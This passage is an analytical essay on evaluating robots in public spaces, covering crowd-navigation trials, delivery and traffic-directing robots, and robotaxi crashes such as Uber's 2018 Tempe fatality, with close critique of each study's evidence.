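The EU-funded CrowdBot project tested a robot on the streets of Lausanne, Switzerland. *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation* (Paez-Granados, He and colleagues, 2022) reports 110 runs with Qolo, a powered vehicle that people with impaired legs ride standing up. Of these runs, 95 were on a street during a farmers' market and 15 were at a Christmas market.

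Two controllers drove Qolo autonomously towards a fixed point. One avoided people mainly by turning and the other mainly by slowing down. Under shared control, the rider chose the direction and the software helped to avoid people. To compare the three fairly, the team selected runs with similar crowd densities, which the cafeteria totals don't do:

| | Mainly turning | Mainly slowing | Shared control |
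|---|---|---|---|
| Runs compared | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Average density (people per m²) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Closest distance to a person | 1.19 m | 1.08 m | 1.20 m |
| Time on an empty route ÷ time in the crowd | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Entries into the safety margin per run | 3.5 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Contacts with people or their belongings | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The paper's headline density of up to one person per square metre is a peak. In a separate comparison by density, the densest group averaged 0.26 people per square metre within 2.5 metres of the robot, or about five people in a circle of 20 square metres, which is roughly the area of the cafeteria test floor. The robot's sensors may have missed people hidden behind others, but most of these runs were probably more like a busy street than a packed crowd.

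In that comparison, the time ratio fell from 0.30 at medium density to 0.20 at high density. A trip therefore took a little over three times as long as on an empty route at medium density and about five times as long at high density, though Paez-Granados and colleagues call the change a 10% drop. An earlier test of Qolo at a Lausanne market, reported in *Avoiding Dense and Dynamic Obstacles in Enclosed Spaces* (2021), found no correlation between density and travel time.

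All seven contacts were at the front bumper. In five, the rider or a supervisor outside pressed the emergency stop. The other two were with a shopping trolley, at forces below the 45-newton threshold at which the software was meant to react. The team had designed Qolo to slide along a person after contact, at a limited force, because people can stumble over a robot that freezes in a moving crowd. None of the seven contacts tested this sliding behaviour.

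No contacts occurred in the 13 high-density runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could still be about one contact in five runs. The team rightly says there were too few contacts to rank the controllers.

The rider acted as safety operator even when Qolo drove itself. A university ethics committee, the police and the city offices for mobility and for parks approved the experiments. Bystanders who commented were positive about the technology, though they may have been more favorable because the rider visibly needed it.

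Qolo sometimes drove into shops, went the wrong way through an entrance or stopped in the middle of a queue. Shared control mostly avoided this because the rider recognised a queue. A robot could cause this kind of nuisance while keeping a good distance and touching no one, so none of the figures in the table measure it.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent trials have taken robots to more kinds of places, using their own sensors instead of overhead cameras. Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, drove a 20 kg robot around a university campus in Munich. Their planner predicts how the two people likeliest to collide with the robot will react to it, and treats everyone else as a static obstacle. The preliminary results cover 6.73 km and just under two hours:

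| | Campus centre | Pavements | Indoors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3.75 km | 2.02 km | 0.96 km | 6.73 km |
| Manual takeovers | 20 | 27 | 2 | 49 |
| Distance per takeover | 188 m | 75 m | 480 m | 137 m |
| Average number of people detected | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | – |

The robot needed help about as often per metre as the four-legged robot on Etna. The team attributes the high number of interventions on pavements to the robot's inability to detect downward steps, because of which it sometimes tried to drive off the kerb. About three people were in view, so the trial tested navigation in a populated place more than in a dense crowd.

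*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that looks for a group of people going the robot's way and follows them. A robot using it crossed a busy area of a science museum 20 times, often with around 10 people to avoid, and the team observed no collisions or freezing. Twenty runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15% (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence). As a condition of permission for the experiment, the robot moved only while a person held its handle, so visitors may have been making room for that person rather than for the robot.

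Other trials are closer to demonstrations. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) shows one collision-free run at an exhibition venue and calls for broader field studies. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) presents example runs in an outdoor gym, an underground station and a shopping mall. In the mall, the robot travelled 109 metres and avoided a pedestrian who emerged from a blind corner.

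Unlike the study by Trautman and colleagues more than a decade earlier, none of these four trials compared several planners in the field. They show that robots can find people with their own sensors in many settings, but they provide little evidence about which planner is safest in a crowd.

### What researchers measure

*Principles and guidelines for evaluating social robot navigation* (Francis et al., 2025) lists eight principles for a robot that moves among people: safety, comfort, legibility (people can tell what it is about to do), politeness, social competency, understanding of others, proactivity and responsiveness to context. Safety is the easiest to measure. Politeness is harder, because a robot that cuts through a queue is rude however far it stays from the people in it.

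Most studies report whether the robot reached its goal, how long it took, how far it travelled and whether it collided. The most common social measures concern distance, such as the closest approach to a person or the share of the route on which the robot kept out of people's personal space. Distance and travel time can conflict. In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues in which people reacted to the robot, a planner that headed directly for the goal kept an average minimum distance of 2.0 metres and took 28 seconds, while HiCrowd kept 1.5 metres and took 19 seconds. Which result is better depends on the relative importance of distance and speed, which may differ between a hospital and an airport.

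Disturbance to other people is harder to measure. One method measures the angle between a person's walking direction and the straight line to their goal, but in a public place researchers don't know where a passer-by is going. Even if they knew the goal, they would also need to know how much the person would have swerved without the robot.

Researchers usually measure comfort by asking people. In *Experiments with human subjects*, ten recruits from a university walked through the test area and rated on a five-point scale whether the robot's motion was intrusive, friendly and smooth. They didn't know which planner was running, which is good practice. But students and staff who agreed to meet a robot may be more tolerant of it than hurried commuters.

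Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues (2025), in *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking*, found 130 papers published between January 2020 and July 2025 and analysed the 85 that proposed a navigation algorithm. Researchers surveyed people on site in only 16 of the 85 (19%), and in six of those they also tested a competing algorithm. The review doesn't give the number of evaluations that used a real robot. The nearest figure for evaluations with real people is therefore 16, which is probably too low because a team can run a robot among people without surveying them.

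The review also found that 46 papers used at least one social measure. Of the 26 papers that claimed to beat their competitors, 22 used at most two measures or at most two competing algorithms. It's easier to win on every measure when there are only one or two. Chhetri and colleagues found that 36 of the 69 papers with measures gave no reason for their choice, so some teams may have picked measures that favored their own planner.

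An alternative is to learn a single score from human ratings. *Challenges & Opportunities in Benchmarking Social Robot Navigation* describes a dataset for this, with 4,427 robot trajectories and ratings from 49 people. Only 182 of the trajectories (4%) are real, so a score learned from them could mostly reflect how people judge simulations.

### Scripted, recorded and natural crowds

In a scripted encounter, researchers tell people where to start and where to walk. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) had a participant and a robot approach each other head-on in nine configurations, which varied the robot's initial preference for one side and how the person behaved. The robot came closest to people who were unaware of it. This effect would be hard to isolate in a cafeteria trial, because researchers can't control whether diners notice the robot. But laboratory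 participants know they are in a robot experiment, and one person in an open room can't reproduce a crowd.

Developers can replay the recorded paths of real pedestrians in a simulation and add a robot, which lets them test every planner on the same crowd as often as they like. Replay worked reasonably well for comparing navigation programs in the Quebec forest, because the vehicle's movements didn't affect where the trees stood. But recorded pedestrians can't react to a robot that wasn't there when they walked, so in the simulation they walk straight into it.

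Zhu and colleagues measured how much this matters. They tested five planners on 500 scenes from real recordings, once with replayed people and once with simulated people who started in the same places but avoided the robot. A run failed if the robot collided or ran out of time:

| Planner | Reacting people: collisions | Reacting people: timeouts | Replayed people: collisions | Replayed people: timeouts |
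|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd (follows groups) | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| MPC (heads directly for the goal) | 0% | 2% | 9% | 15% |
| CrowdAttn (learned in simulation) | 0% | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| ORCA (fixed avoidance rules) | 0% | 23% | 26% | 13% |
| SARL (learned in simulation) | 0% | 22% | 71% | 5% |

Every planner collided with people, but only in the replays, where people didn't react to the robot. CrowdAttn succeeded slightly more often than MPC among people who reacted (100% against 98%) but much less often in the replays (55% against 76%), so a developer could make either planner look better by choosing the type of test.

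Real people presumably react to a robot more than the replayed pedestrians, who don't respond to it at all, and less than the simulated ones. The simulated pedestrians avoided the robot according to ORCA, a set of rules in which everyone shares the work of avoiding a collision, and none of them were distracted by a phone. Zhu and colleagues defend the replays as a test of whether a robot can get through without making anyone deviate, and as realistic for small robots that people overlook. The first robot in the cafeteria, which was hard to notice, supports the second point. Replay is a useful stress test, but its collision rates don't predict collisions on a real street.

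Trials in uncontrolled public places show how people really react to a robot, including in ways that no developer would think of simulating. One diner noticed that the cafeteria robot turned on the spot to look for a free path, and moved round with it to stay in front. But each planner is tested on a different crowd, which makes comparison harder. The Lausanne team had to leave out 40 of its 92 usable runs from the farmers' market to get comparable crowd densities. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the operator near the robot may also affect how people behave.

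Teams can combine the designs. They can use replays to find planners that depend too much on people moving aside, and scripted encounters to find out why. They can then count contacts and interventions in a public trial to see whether the results hold.

### Should a robot expect people to give way?

Khambhaita and Alami (2017), in *Viewing Robot Navigation in Human Environment as a Cooperative Activity*, argue that people help each other move through shared spaces, especially narrow ones, and that a robot can only be as efficient as a person if it plans for this help. Their planner calculates paths for the robot and the human together, in effect proposing a way for them to pass each other. In the corridor example, the robot can't pass unless the two people move, which supports their argument.

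The danger is that someone doesn't move. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) notes that people often expect cooperation from others, but that some are distracted or in a rush. Suppose a robot drives at speed $v$ towards a person walking at speed $w$. If the planner takes $r$ seconds to register that the person isn't yielding, and the robot brakes at a rate $b$, the robot needs a distance of

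$$D = vr + \frac{v^2}{2b} + w\left(r+\frac{v}{b}\right)$$

to stop before they meet. With $v = 1$ m/s, $w = 1.4$ m/s, $r = 0.5$ s and $b = 1$ m/s², this is 3.1 metres. At the cafeteria robot's top speed of 0.3 m/s, it is 1.3 metres. A faster robot therefore has to give up on cooperation much earlier. Even a small share of people who don't yield matters, because if it is 1%, a robot with 500 encounters a day meets five of them daily.

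People may also cooperate less with robots than planners assume. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) measured whether each party's movements made a future collision more or less likely. At both test sites, the robot did significantly more to avoid people than they did to avoid it. At one site, people were on average not even minimally cooperative. This is a problem for planners that assume both sides contribute equally to avoiding collisions. Perhaps people cooperated less because they had learned that the robot would get out of their way.

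Defenders of cooperative planning reply that the robot can revise its plan. Samavi and colleagues recalculate the plan ten times per second, so a person who keeps walking straight soon changes the forecast. They also require every plan to be free of collisions, but they check this only against the forecast, in which people move aside according to ORCA's rules. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the forecast. In their simulations, the differences between planners that model people's reactions and one that doesn't also shrank when position estimates were noisy.

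Planning without counting on people to move is also risky. The noncooperative planner in the cafeteria did this and had the most unsafe runs. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tries to avoid the choice by predicting where the robot could get stuck and steering around those zones, but this requires somewhere else to go. HiCrowd follows people instead of relying on them to move. When nobody reacted to the robot, HiCrowd still collided in 12% of the scenes from real recordings, slightly more than MPC, though it never ran out of time.

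On balance, the evidence favours a planner that relies on people to cooperate but estimates how likely each person is to do so, lowers that estimate when someone fails to react, and keeps enough distance to stop. The cafeteria trial can't show whether such a planner is safe around people who don't yield, because the operator stopped the robot in those cases. A scripted trial could test this if some participants walked towards the robot while reading from a phone and a padded dummy replaced them in the full-speed runs.

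## Service robots in a shopping mall and on city streets

Crowd planners mostly model people as pedestrians walking to a destination. Deployed robots also meet people who are interested in the robot or can't get past it. Children have hit robots in a Japanese mall, tourists in Hangzhou have asked a humanoid traffic warden to applaud, and pedestrians in California have swerved widely around delivery robots.

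### Two hours in a mall corridor

Researchers at ATR, an institute in Kyoto, saw a man in a shopping mall jump aside when he suddenly found a robot in front of him. The robot was already avoiding him on a collision-free path. In *Towards a socially acceptable collision avoidance for a mobile robot* (2014), Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues suspected that it had turned too late for a person to feel safe. They built a controller that makes a robot give way as a pedestrian would.

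The controller uses the social force model, which describes walking as if forces pushed people around. The velocity $v_i$ of person $i$ changes according to

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac{v_i^0-v_i}{\tau}+\sum_{j\neq i}f_{ij}.$$

Here $v_i^0$ is the velocity the person would choose on an empty floor, $\tau$ sets how quickly they return to it, and $f_{ij}$ is the push away from person $j$. In the simplest version, the push at distance $d$ has strength $A\,e^{-d/B}$, where $A$ sets its size and $B$ its range. The version used in the mall also predicts collisions from how both parties are moving, so the robot can react early.

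To find $A$ and $B$, the team had 14 people walk towards the robot nine times each while it drove straight at them. They avoided it much as people avoid each other. The robot accelerates slowly and can't step sideways, so the team increased both values by half to make its real path resemble a pedestrian's. A separate safety check covered the next 1.5 seconds. The robot needs 1.25 seconds to stop from its top speed of 0.75 m/s when braking at 0.6 m/s², which leaves a quarter of a second for delays.

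The team compared this controller with an older method, the time-varying dynamic window. The older method picks the most efficient collision-free path, assuming that everyone keeps their current velocity, so the robot tends to turn late, or not at all if the person has already moved.

Twenty-five recruits walked towards the robot in the mall corridor, once with each method, to judge comfort. With the pedestrian model, the robot began to turn when it was about 8 metres away and passed them at an average distance of 0.87 metres, compared with 0.76 with the other method. The recruits rated the pedestrian model higher on all three questions, including whether they could keep their preferred speed. But their average speed hardly differed (1.16 and 1.17 m/s), so perhaps they were rating how far they had to swerve.

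To judge safety, the team let the robot drive back and forth among ordinary shoppers for two hours with each method. An operator gave only the start signal. Two people then watched the videos and marked an encounter as "unsafe" if someone seemed to feel in danger and abruptly changed speed or direction:

| | Older method | Pedestrian model |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 27 | 27 |
| People who came within 5 m | 168 | 160 |
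| "Unsafe" encounters | 6 (3.6%) | 0 |

The robot never hit anyone while using the older method, so counting collisions would not have revealed that method's fault. The two viewers agreed closely, although they may have been able to tell from the robot's movements which method was running. A group calmly parting to let the robot through would count as safe under this definition, even if people found the robot rude.

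If the method made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. But that figure assumes the 328 people reacted independently, and many of them were in families or couples, where one late turn can startle everyone in the group. If the six reactions came from three crossings, comparing crossings would be fairer than comparing people, and the chance of such a split would be about 24%. Shiomi and colleagues don't report how the six reactions were spread across crossings.

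The two hours also included only about 13 minutes of crossings, because the test area was 20 metres long and the robot, at 0.7 m/s, took about half a minute for each of its 27 crossings. None of the 160 encounters was unsafe, which is consistent with a rate of unsafe encounters of up to 1.9%. At that rate, a robot that met 1,000 people a day could startle 19 of them.

The robot also relied on eight laser scanners and a tracking system in the mall to find people. The team expects the controller to work with onboard sensors, but less well, because a robot among shoppers can't see as far. Most delivery robots would have to work without sensors installed along the street.

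### Children who block and hit the robot

Shiomi and colleagues did not model people who approach a robot on purpose. They argue that safe navigation doesn't require it, because someone who walks up to a robot knows it is there and is unlikely to behave dangerously. This is plausible for the person's safety, but someone who knows where the robot is can also block or kick it.

*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), by Dražen Brščić, Takayuki Kanda and two colleagues, describes how children treated a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Many persistently stood in its way, some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it. The team used these cases to build a statistical model of when abuse happens. The risk was higher when children were near the robot and no adults were close by.

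The robot combined this model with a simulation of how the people around it would move. It could then estimate the risk of abuse along different routes and leave before any abuse started, typically by heading towards adults. This reduced the abuse in a test in the mall.

The strategy is easy to implement and doesn't require the robot to confront a child, but it has drawbacks that a count of kicks leaves out. The robot isn't doing its job while it escapes, and it may also escape from children who meant no harm. Suppose 2% of groups of children would abuse the robot, and the program recognises 80% of those groups but raises a false alarm for 10% of the others (all three figures are invented). Out of 1,000 groups, the robot would flee from 16 abusive ones and 98 harmless ones. For a robot that gives directions or advertises a shop, avoiding 98 harmless groups might be worse than the occasional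 kick.

Fleeing to adults also works only if some are nearby, which is more likely in a mall than on a quiet street after school. A delivery robot has a customer waiting and usually only one sensible route, so it can't leave that route whenever children gather.

### Delivery robots on pavements

Cities can limit the number of robots in a pilot and how far each may go from a human minder. San Francisco's 2017 rules allowed three delivery robots per company and nine in the whole city, and required a minder to stay within 30 feet. A minder can quickly move a robot that blocks the way. But passers-by may behave better when a minder is watching, and operating experience builds up slowly with only nine robots, so a pilot like this is weak evidence of what would happen if a hundred robots drove around alone.

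In West Hollywood, California, the company Serve Robotics already runs delivery robots regularly. Marohn (2025), in *Navigating Shared Space*, watched 25 encounters between these robots and pedestrians. He recorded whether people veered, stopped or changed speed, along with the width of the pavement, how busy it was, and how the robot approached:

| Reaction | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Veered less than 1 m | 5 | 20% |
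| Veered 1 to 3 m | 4 | 16% |
| Veered more than 3 m | 2 | 8% |
| Stopped or slowed down | 5 | 20% |
| No reaction | 9 | 36% |

These 25 cases are enough to show that people often adjust to a delivery robot, but not to estimate how often. Eleven people veered (44%). If the 25 cases were a random sample, the 95% interval would be 24% to 65%, and the interval for veering by more than 3 metres would be 1% to 26%. The sample probably wasn't random, since one person observed one city for a few days.

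The study also lacks a baseline. People veer and slow down for pushchairs, dogs and each other, but Marohn did not count how often they did so on the same pavements without a robot. If 40% of pedestrians veer for an oncoming person, then 44% for a robot is unremarkable.

Comparisons within the sample are weaker still. On pavements less than 2 metres wide, 40% of people veered by at least a metre, compared with 25% on pavements wider than 4 metres. Narrow pavements plausibly cause more trouble, but Marohn gives no counts for these groups. Only six people in the sample veered by a metre or more, so the 40% can hardly be more than six out of 15, and it could be two out of five. A study would need about 150 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 40% and 25%.

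Some figures also conflict. By the table's counts, 16 people (64%) reacted to the robot, but Marohn also describes 64% of reactions as "neutral", with no significant change of path. He presents the study as preliminary and rightly asks for a larger one. A city could not use this sample to set a minimum pavement width for robots.

### When a stopped robot is the hazard

Marohn found that pedestrians on narrow pavements deviated by an average of 2 metres. These pavements were less than 2 metres wide, so some people must have left them, and he describes pedestrians veering into the street on busy stretches. A kerb that a healthy adult can step off and back onto may be impassable for someone in a wheelchair.

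A robot that stops can still block people, depending on where it stops. For example, a robot 60 cm wide that stopped in the middle of a pavement 1.8 metres wide would leave 60 cm on each side, which is enough for most people on foot but too little for a wheelchair 70 cm wide. If it stopped at the edge, it would leave 1.2 metres, enough for either to pass.

In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, described being blocked by a delivery robot while crossing a busy road. The robot was standing on the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road, and the traffic lights were about to change. The university suspended the robots after she reported it. The robot had not touched her, and many engineers would consider it safe for a robot to stand still near a road. A trial that counted only collisions or startled reactions would have missed the incident.

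Small samples are likely to miss such cases. If one pedestrian in 100 uses a wheelchair, there is a 78% chance that 25 encounters will include no wheelchair users, and observing 30 of them would take about 3,000 encounters. Inviting wheelchair users to a scripted trial with robots on ramps, at bus stops and beside parked bicycles would be much quicker. The public trial could then record every time a robot narrows the passage below a fixed width, whether or not a wheelchair user is there.

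In *Perceived Appropriateness*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, Zhou (2025) observed people and a robot getting in each other's way in the field. Whether people yielded depended on the width of the path, the robot's behaviour and who the people were. They expected more of the robot in narrow spaces. In a later study on narrow spaces, whatever the robot had done wrong, people strongly preferred it to move aside and stop.

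To follow this advice, a robot has to detect when it has behaved badly. Zhou trained programs to detect how appropriate people found a robot's behaviour. With movement data alone, the programs were right 63% of the time. Adding software estimates of participants' emotion and attention raised this to 68%, and adding participants' own reports raised it to 79%. A robot on a street has to rely on software estimates, so it would still misjudge about one case in three. A fixed rule to keep ramps clear seems more dependable than relying on the robot to detect annoyance.

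### Directing pedestrians in Hangzhou

During the National Day holiday in October 2026, it rained persistently in Hangzhou, and visitors crowded the area around West Lake. The local company DEEP Robotics used the week to test its 1.78-metre-tall DR02 humanoid at road junctions and in a wetland park. Securities Times (2026), in *云深处人形机器人开展国庆实战测试* (roughly, "DEEP Robotics' humanoids begin National Day field tests"), refers to "a batch" of robots but does not give the number.

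The robots wore fluorescent vests with the word "test" on the chest. When the light turned green, they spread their arms to wave pedestrians across. They also reminded riders of electric bikes to wear helmets and told people who had crossed the stop line to step back. Company staff said in Hangzhou Net's *最萌“打工人”执勤* (2026) (roughly, "The cutest worker on duty") that the main aim was to check that the robots could work continuously in prolonged rain. They added that the DR02 has an IP66 rating, meaning its casing keeps out dust and strong jets of water.

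A week of operation in the rain could add useful evidence to an IP66 test, because the water-jet part of that test can be over in minutes and doesn't cover slippery road markings or raindrops on a camera lens. Hangzhou Net concludes that the field trial verified continuous operation in bad weather and dense crowds, but it doesn't report how long any robot ran, how often one failed or fell, or how many people supervised the robots remotely. Readers therefore can't tell whether the robots ran for 50 hours without a fault or for one hour with three restarts.

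*“你已越线，请退后”西湖景区来了人形机器人* (2026) (roughly, "'You've crossed the line, please step back'") is an account by a reporter for the newspaper Dushi Kuaibao of one morning's work at a junction on Shuguang Road. Police were already managing traffic when he arrived at nine. Half an hour later, company staff wheeled in two large boxes and spent another half an hour adjusting a robot before it stepped out. An employee then steered it across the zebra crossing and back. A passer-by worried that it would fall off the kerb, but it stepped down smoothly.

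The employee said the robot can navigate and avoid obstacles on the crossing by itself. It may well be able to, but he was controlling it on this walk. It is also hard to tell what the robot contributed, because police were present and the pedestrians who waited at the line may have been obeying them. A fairer test would compare how many people cross on red at the same junction with the robot switched on, with it switched off, and without it.

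Some people approached the robot for reasons unrelated to its job. A girl visiting with her mother asked it to clap and make a heart with its hands, and it did both. A street cleaner took a photo for her son, who is studying robotics. The attention was friendly, but a robot responding to such requests at a junction may not be monitoring the traffic, and a crowd filming at the kerb could become an obstruction.

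In a press release on 8 November, after its robots had worked at the Hangzhou Marathon, DEEP Robotics (2026) described earlier tests at a music festival and at the marathon's expo. The festival, on 25 October, had about 37,000 spectators, and the tests there included remote takeover. The company states that the robots met the required performance criteria, but the release gives neither the criteria nor the results, so readers can't tell, for example, how often a robot was allowed to fall.

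The company also says that it did not run extreme obstacle-avoidance tests in dense crowds or use spectators as test subjects. It was right not to push a person-sized machine to its limits among festival visitors, but the tests therefore can't show how the robot copes when someone suddenly steps in front of it in a crowd, which is when avoidance matters most. The spectators were still affected by the trial, because the robot waved people across a road. They were bystanders, like the holidaymakers at West Lake.

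According to DEEP Robotics, a robot at the marathon would end its patrol and switch to a safe standby mode if its way was completely blocked. This is sensible on an open square, but a robot on standby in a narrow exit, with thousands of people behind it, could cause the same trouble as the delivery robot on the kerb ramp.

### Four months of police robots

Hangzhou's traffic police have used a separate fleet of 15 robots since the May Day holiday. 骆 and 李 (2026), in *劝导交通违法23万余次 日均在岗9小时以上 杭州这位“交警”又有新技能了* (roughly, "Over 230,000 traffic reminders and more than nine hours a day on duty"), report that the robots work from 7:30 to 18:30 with a midday break for charging. By mid-September, the robots had reminded people of traffic rules more than 230,000 times.

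If all 15 robots worked nine hours on each of about 137 days, they ran for some 18,500 robot-hours in total, and each gave a reminder about every five minutes. That would be far more evidence of endurance than any of the humanoid walks and climbs provided, although the account omits breakdowns and replacements. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, because the total doesn't show how many reminders were mistaken or whether people obeyed them. If 2% were wrong, the robots would have falsely admonished 4,600 people.

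The police also say the robots improved officers' workload at peak times by 30% to 50%, but don't explain how they measured this. The September upgrades are more informative because they show what problems emerged during four months on the street. Tourists couldn't hear the robots or make themselves understood over the traffic, so the robots got noise-reducing microphones and now show maps on a chest screen. Each robot also faced in a roughly fixed direction and missed what happened elsewhere at the junction, so the new software lets it turn. Engineers could have found both problems in a week, but only by testing a robot at a noisy junction with real tourists.

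### First encounters and the hundredth

People treat a new machine differently from one they are used to. This novelty effect makes it risky to predict the public's later behaviour from a short trial. On the first day, passers-by may stop to film a robot, obey it out of surprise or keep a wary distance. After a hundred encounters, they may ignore it, find it irritating or know how to make it stop.

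The effect can distort a trial in either direction. Abuse may be highest in the first week if curiosity draws crowds of children. But it may also increase later, because children who pass the robot every day have time to discover that it halts whenever someone stands in front of it, while those who see it once may only stare. Acceptance can also change with repeated exposure. A spoken reminder to wear a helmet may charm a tourist, but a commuter hearing it for the fiftieth time may enjoy it less.

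To measure the effect, researchers need to meet the same people repeatedly, which is easier in a school than in a mall. In 2004 Takayuki Kanda and colleagues published an 18-day trial in a Japanese elementary school, where two robots spoke English with the pupils. Wireless tags recorded which children came near. The children interacted with the robots often in the first week and much less in the second, though some kept coming back. If the trial had ended after five days, the team would have greatly overestimated the children's interest in the robots.

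The novelty wears off for each person separately, so it can last much longer in a place with many new visitors. When 骆 and 李 visited one of the police robots in September, passers-by were still stopping to take photos after more than four months. The junction is on a main route to West Lake, and many of them had probably never seen the robot before. In West Hollywood, where delivery robots are a regular sight, only two of the 25 pedestrians showed curiosity. Residents may have got used to the robots, but these numbers are too small to establish that.

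Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40% of people stop to film a robot the first time they meet it and 5% do once they are used to it. On the first day of a trial, 40% would stop to film at every site. Some months later, 36.5% would do so at a tourist spot where nine in ten people are newcomers, but 8.5% would at a commuter junction where one in ten is. A company that tested only at West Lake could wrongly conclude that the public never tires of its robots.

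Staff can correct for this without tracking anyone by asking a sample of passers-by how often they have met the robot before, and reporting reactions separately for newcomers and regulars. They can also include at least one site that the same people use every day, such as a suburban station or the route to a school, and count blocked paths, kicks and ignored instructions there each week until the numbers stop changing.

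## Robotaxis in traffic, bad weather and crowds

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers without a human driver. No other machine has such a long record of testing on people who did not sign up for it, and one mistake by a robotaxi can do far more harm than one by a delivery robot. Developers therefore expose the public to these cars in steps, removing a safeguard at each one.

### From a closed course to paid rides

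Developers first test a robotaxi on a closed course. They justify moving it to public roads by showing that it handles every scripted scene, usually after many more runs in simulation. There it drives with a safety operator behind the wheel. Developers justify the next step largely by showing that operators rarely have to take over, which is the same kind of evidence as the intervention counts from Etna.

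In the third step, the car drives with nobody inside and only remote staff to help. This protects passengers, but not bystanders, from the car's early mistakes. The Cruise car that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023 was empty. Paid service comes last, and the main argument for expanding it is that the cars' crash record compares well with human drivers' record.

The California DMV issues separate permits for driverless testing and for deployment, as its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) shows, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge fares. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and charged for them from June 2022, according to an investigation report by outside lawyers that Cruise (2024) filed with the commission.

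Regulators may still intervene after approving a robotaxi service. Koopman recounts in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that a Cruise car collided with a fire engine a week after the commission's latest approval, injuring a passenger. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go:

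| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
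| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. That left it with only one position, and it needed at least two to detect that she was moving. When it kept a classification a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it didn't predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk unless it had already tracked them doing so.

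The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over, but it gave the operator no warning during that second. After that, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

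The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's data, a car braking within both limits would still have hit her at about 35 mph, even without the one-second wait. If it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, it would have hit her at about 17 mph, a speed most pedestrians survive.

Uber had some reason to fear false alarms. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. It isn't clear from the report whether needless braking caused any of these rear-end crashes, but more needless braking would presumably have caused more of them.

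Uber's car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during tests because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, had similar results on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

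### An operator with almost nothing to do

The safety operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react.

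The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blames Uber for expecting her to stay alert without checking that she did. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, so the remaining operator had to log events on a tablet while also watching the road. A camera in the car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

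The safety operator had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. According to research cited by the NTSB, people get worse at noticing a machine's failures as those failures become rarer. A safety operator is therefore least reliable when the software is good enough to seem trustworthy, which is also when a developer starts to think about removing the operator.

This weakens the evidence from the second step. On the previous lap, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Nothing happened, so those seconds would have counted as driving without an intervention. Few takeovers can mean that the car drove well or that nobody was watching. To tell which, a developer has to record where operators look and what the car does while they look away.

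When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two operators in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a camera system to alert operators who look away for several seconds. These are good measures, but the operators' task is still dull. Software that brakes for a person in the road is better protection than relying on an operator to brake.

### A safe stop that lasted a twentieth of a second

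On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the lane of a Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

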